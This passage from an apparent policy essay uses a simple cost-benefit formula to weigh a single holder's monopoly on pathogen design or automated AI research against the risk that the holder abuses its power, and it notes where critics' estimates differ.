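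Against the gain stand the abuse that a monopoly makes possible and the benefits that people lose. The monopoly is worthwhile if

G > p × c + b,

where G is the fall in the yearly chance of disaster, p is the extra chance a year that the sole holder abuses its power, c is the cost of that abuse as a share of the cost of a disaster, and b is the value of the lost benefits on the same scale. Suppose that abuse would be half as bad as a disaster, and that the lost medicines, repairs and research are worth 0.5% of one each year. Without licences, the monopoly is worthwhile as long as

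p < (0.076 − 0.005) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 14%.

With good licences as the alternative, the limit falls to

p < (0.020 − 0.005) ÷ 0.5 = 3%.

A monopoly on pathogen design would do fairly little harm, because few people need the capability and a contagious disease is a poor tool for making others obey. It could pass the test even if its benefit were small, provided that vaccine researchers got what they needed. For automated AI research, a successful abuse might let one group rule permanently, which could be as bad as the disaster the monopoly is meant to prevent. Setting c at 1 to reflect this halves the limits, to about 7% and 1.5% a year. A sole holder might well exceed the lower limit, because little could stop it once it was far ahead.

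Nobody knows the real values, so a supporter of monopoly could choose numbers that make it look essential. The formula is more useful for finding where two people disagree. For instance, MacAskill's critics at Forethought mainly expect a higher p, while somebody who fears a race expects a higher G. Better audits could reduce G by making five holders safer, and p by making a single holder easier to catch.
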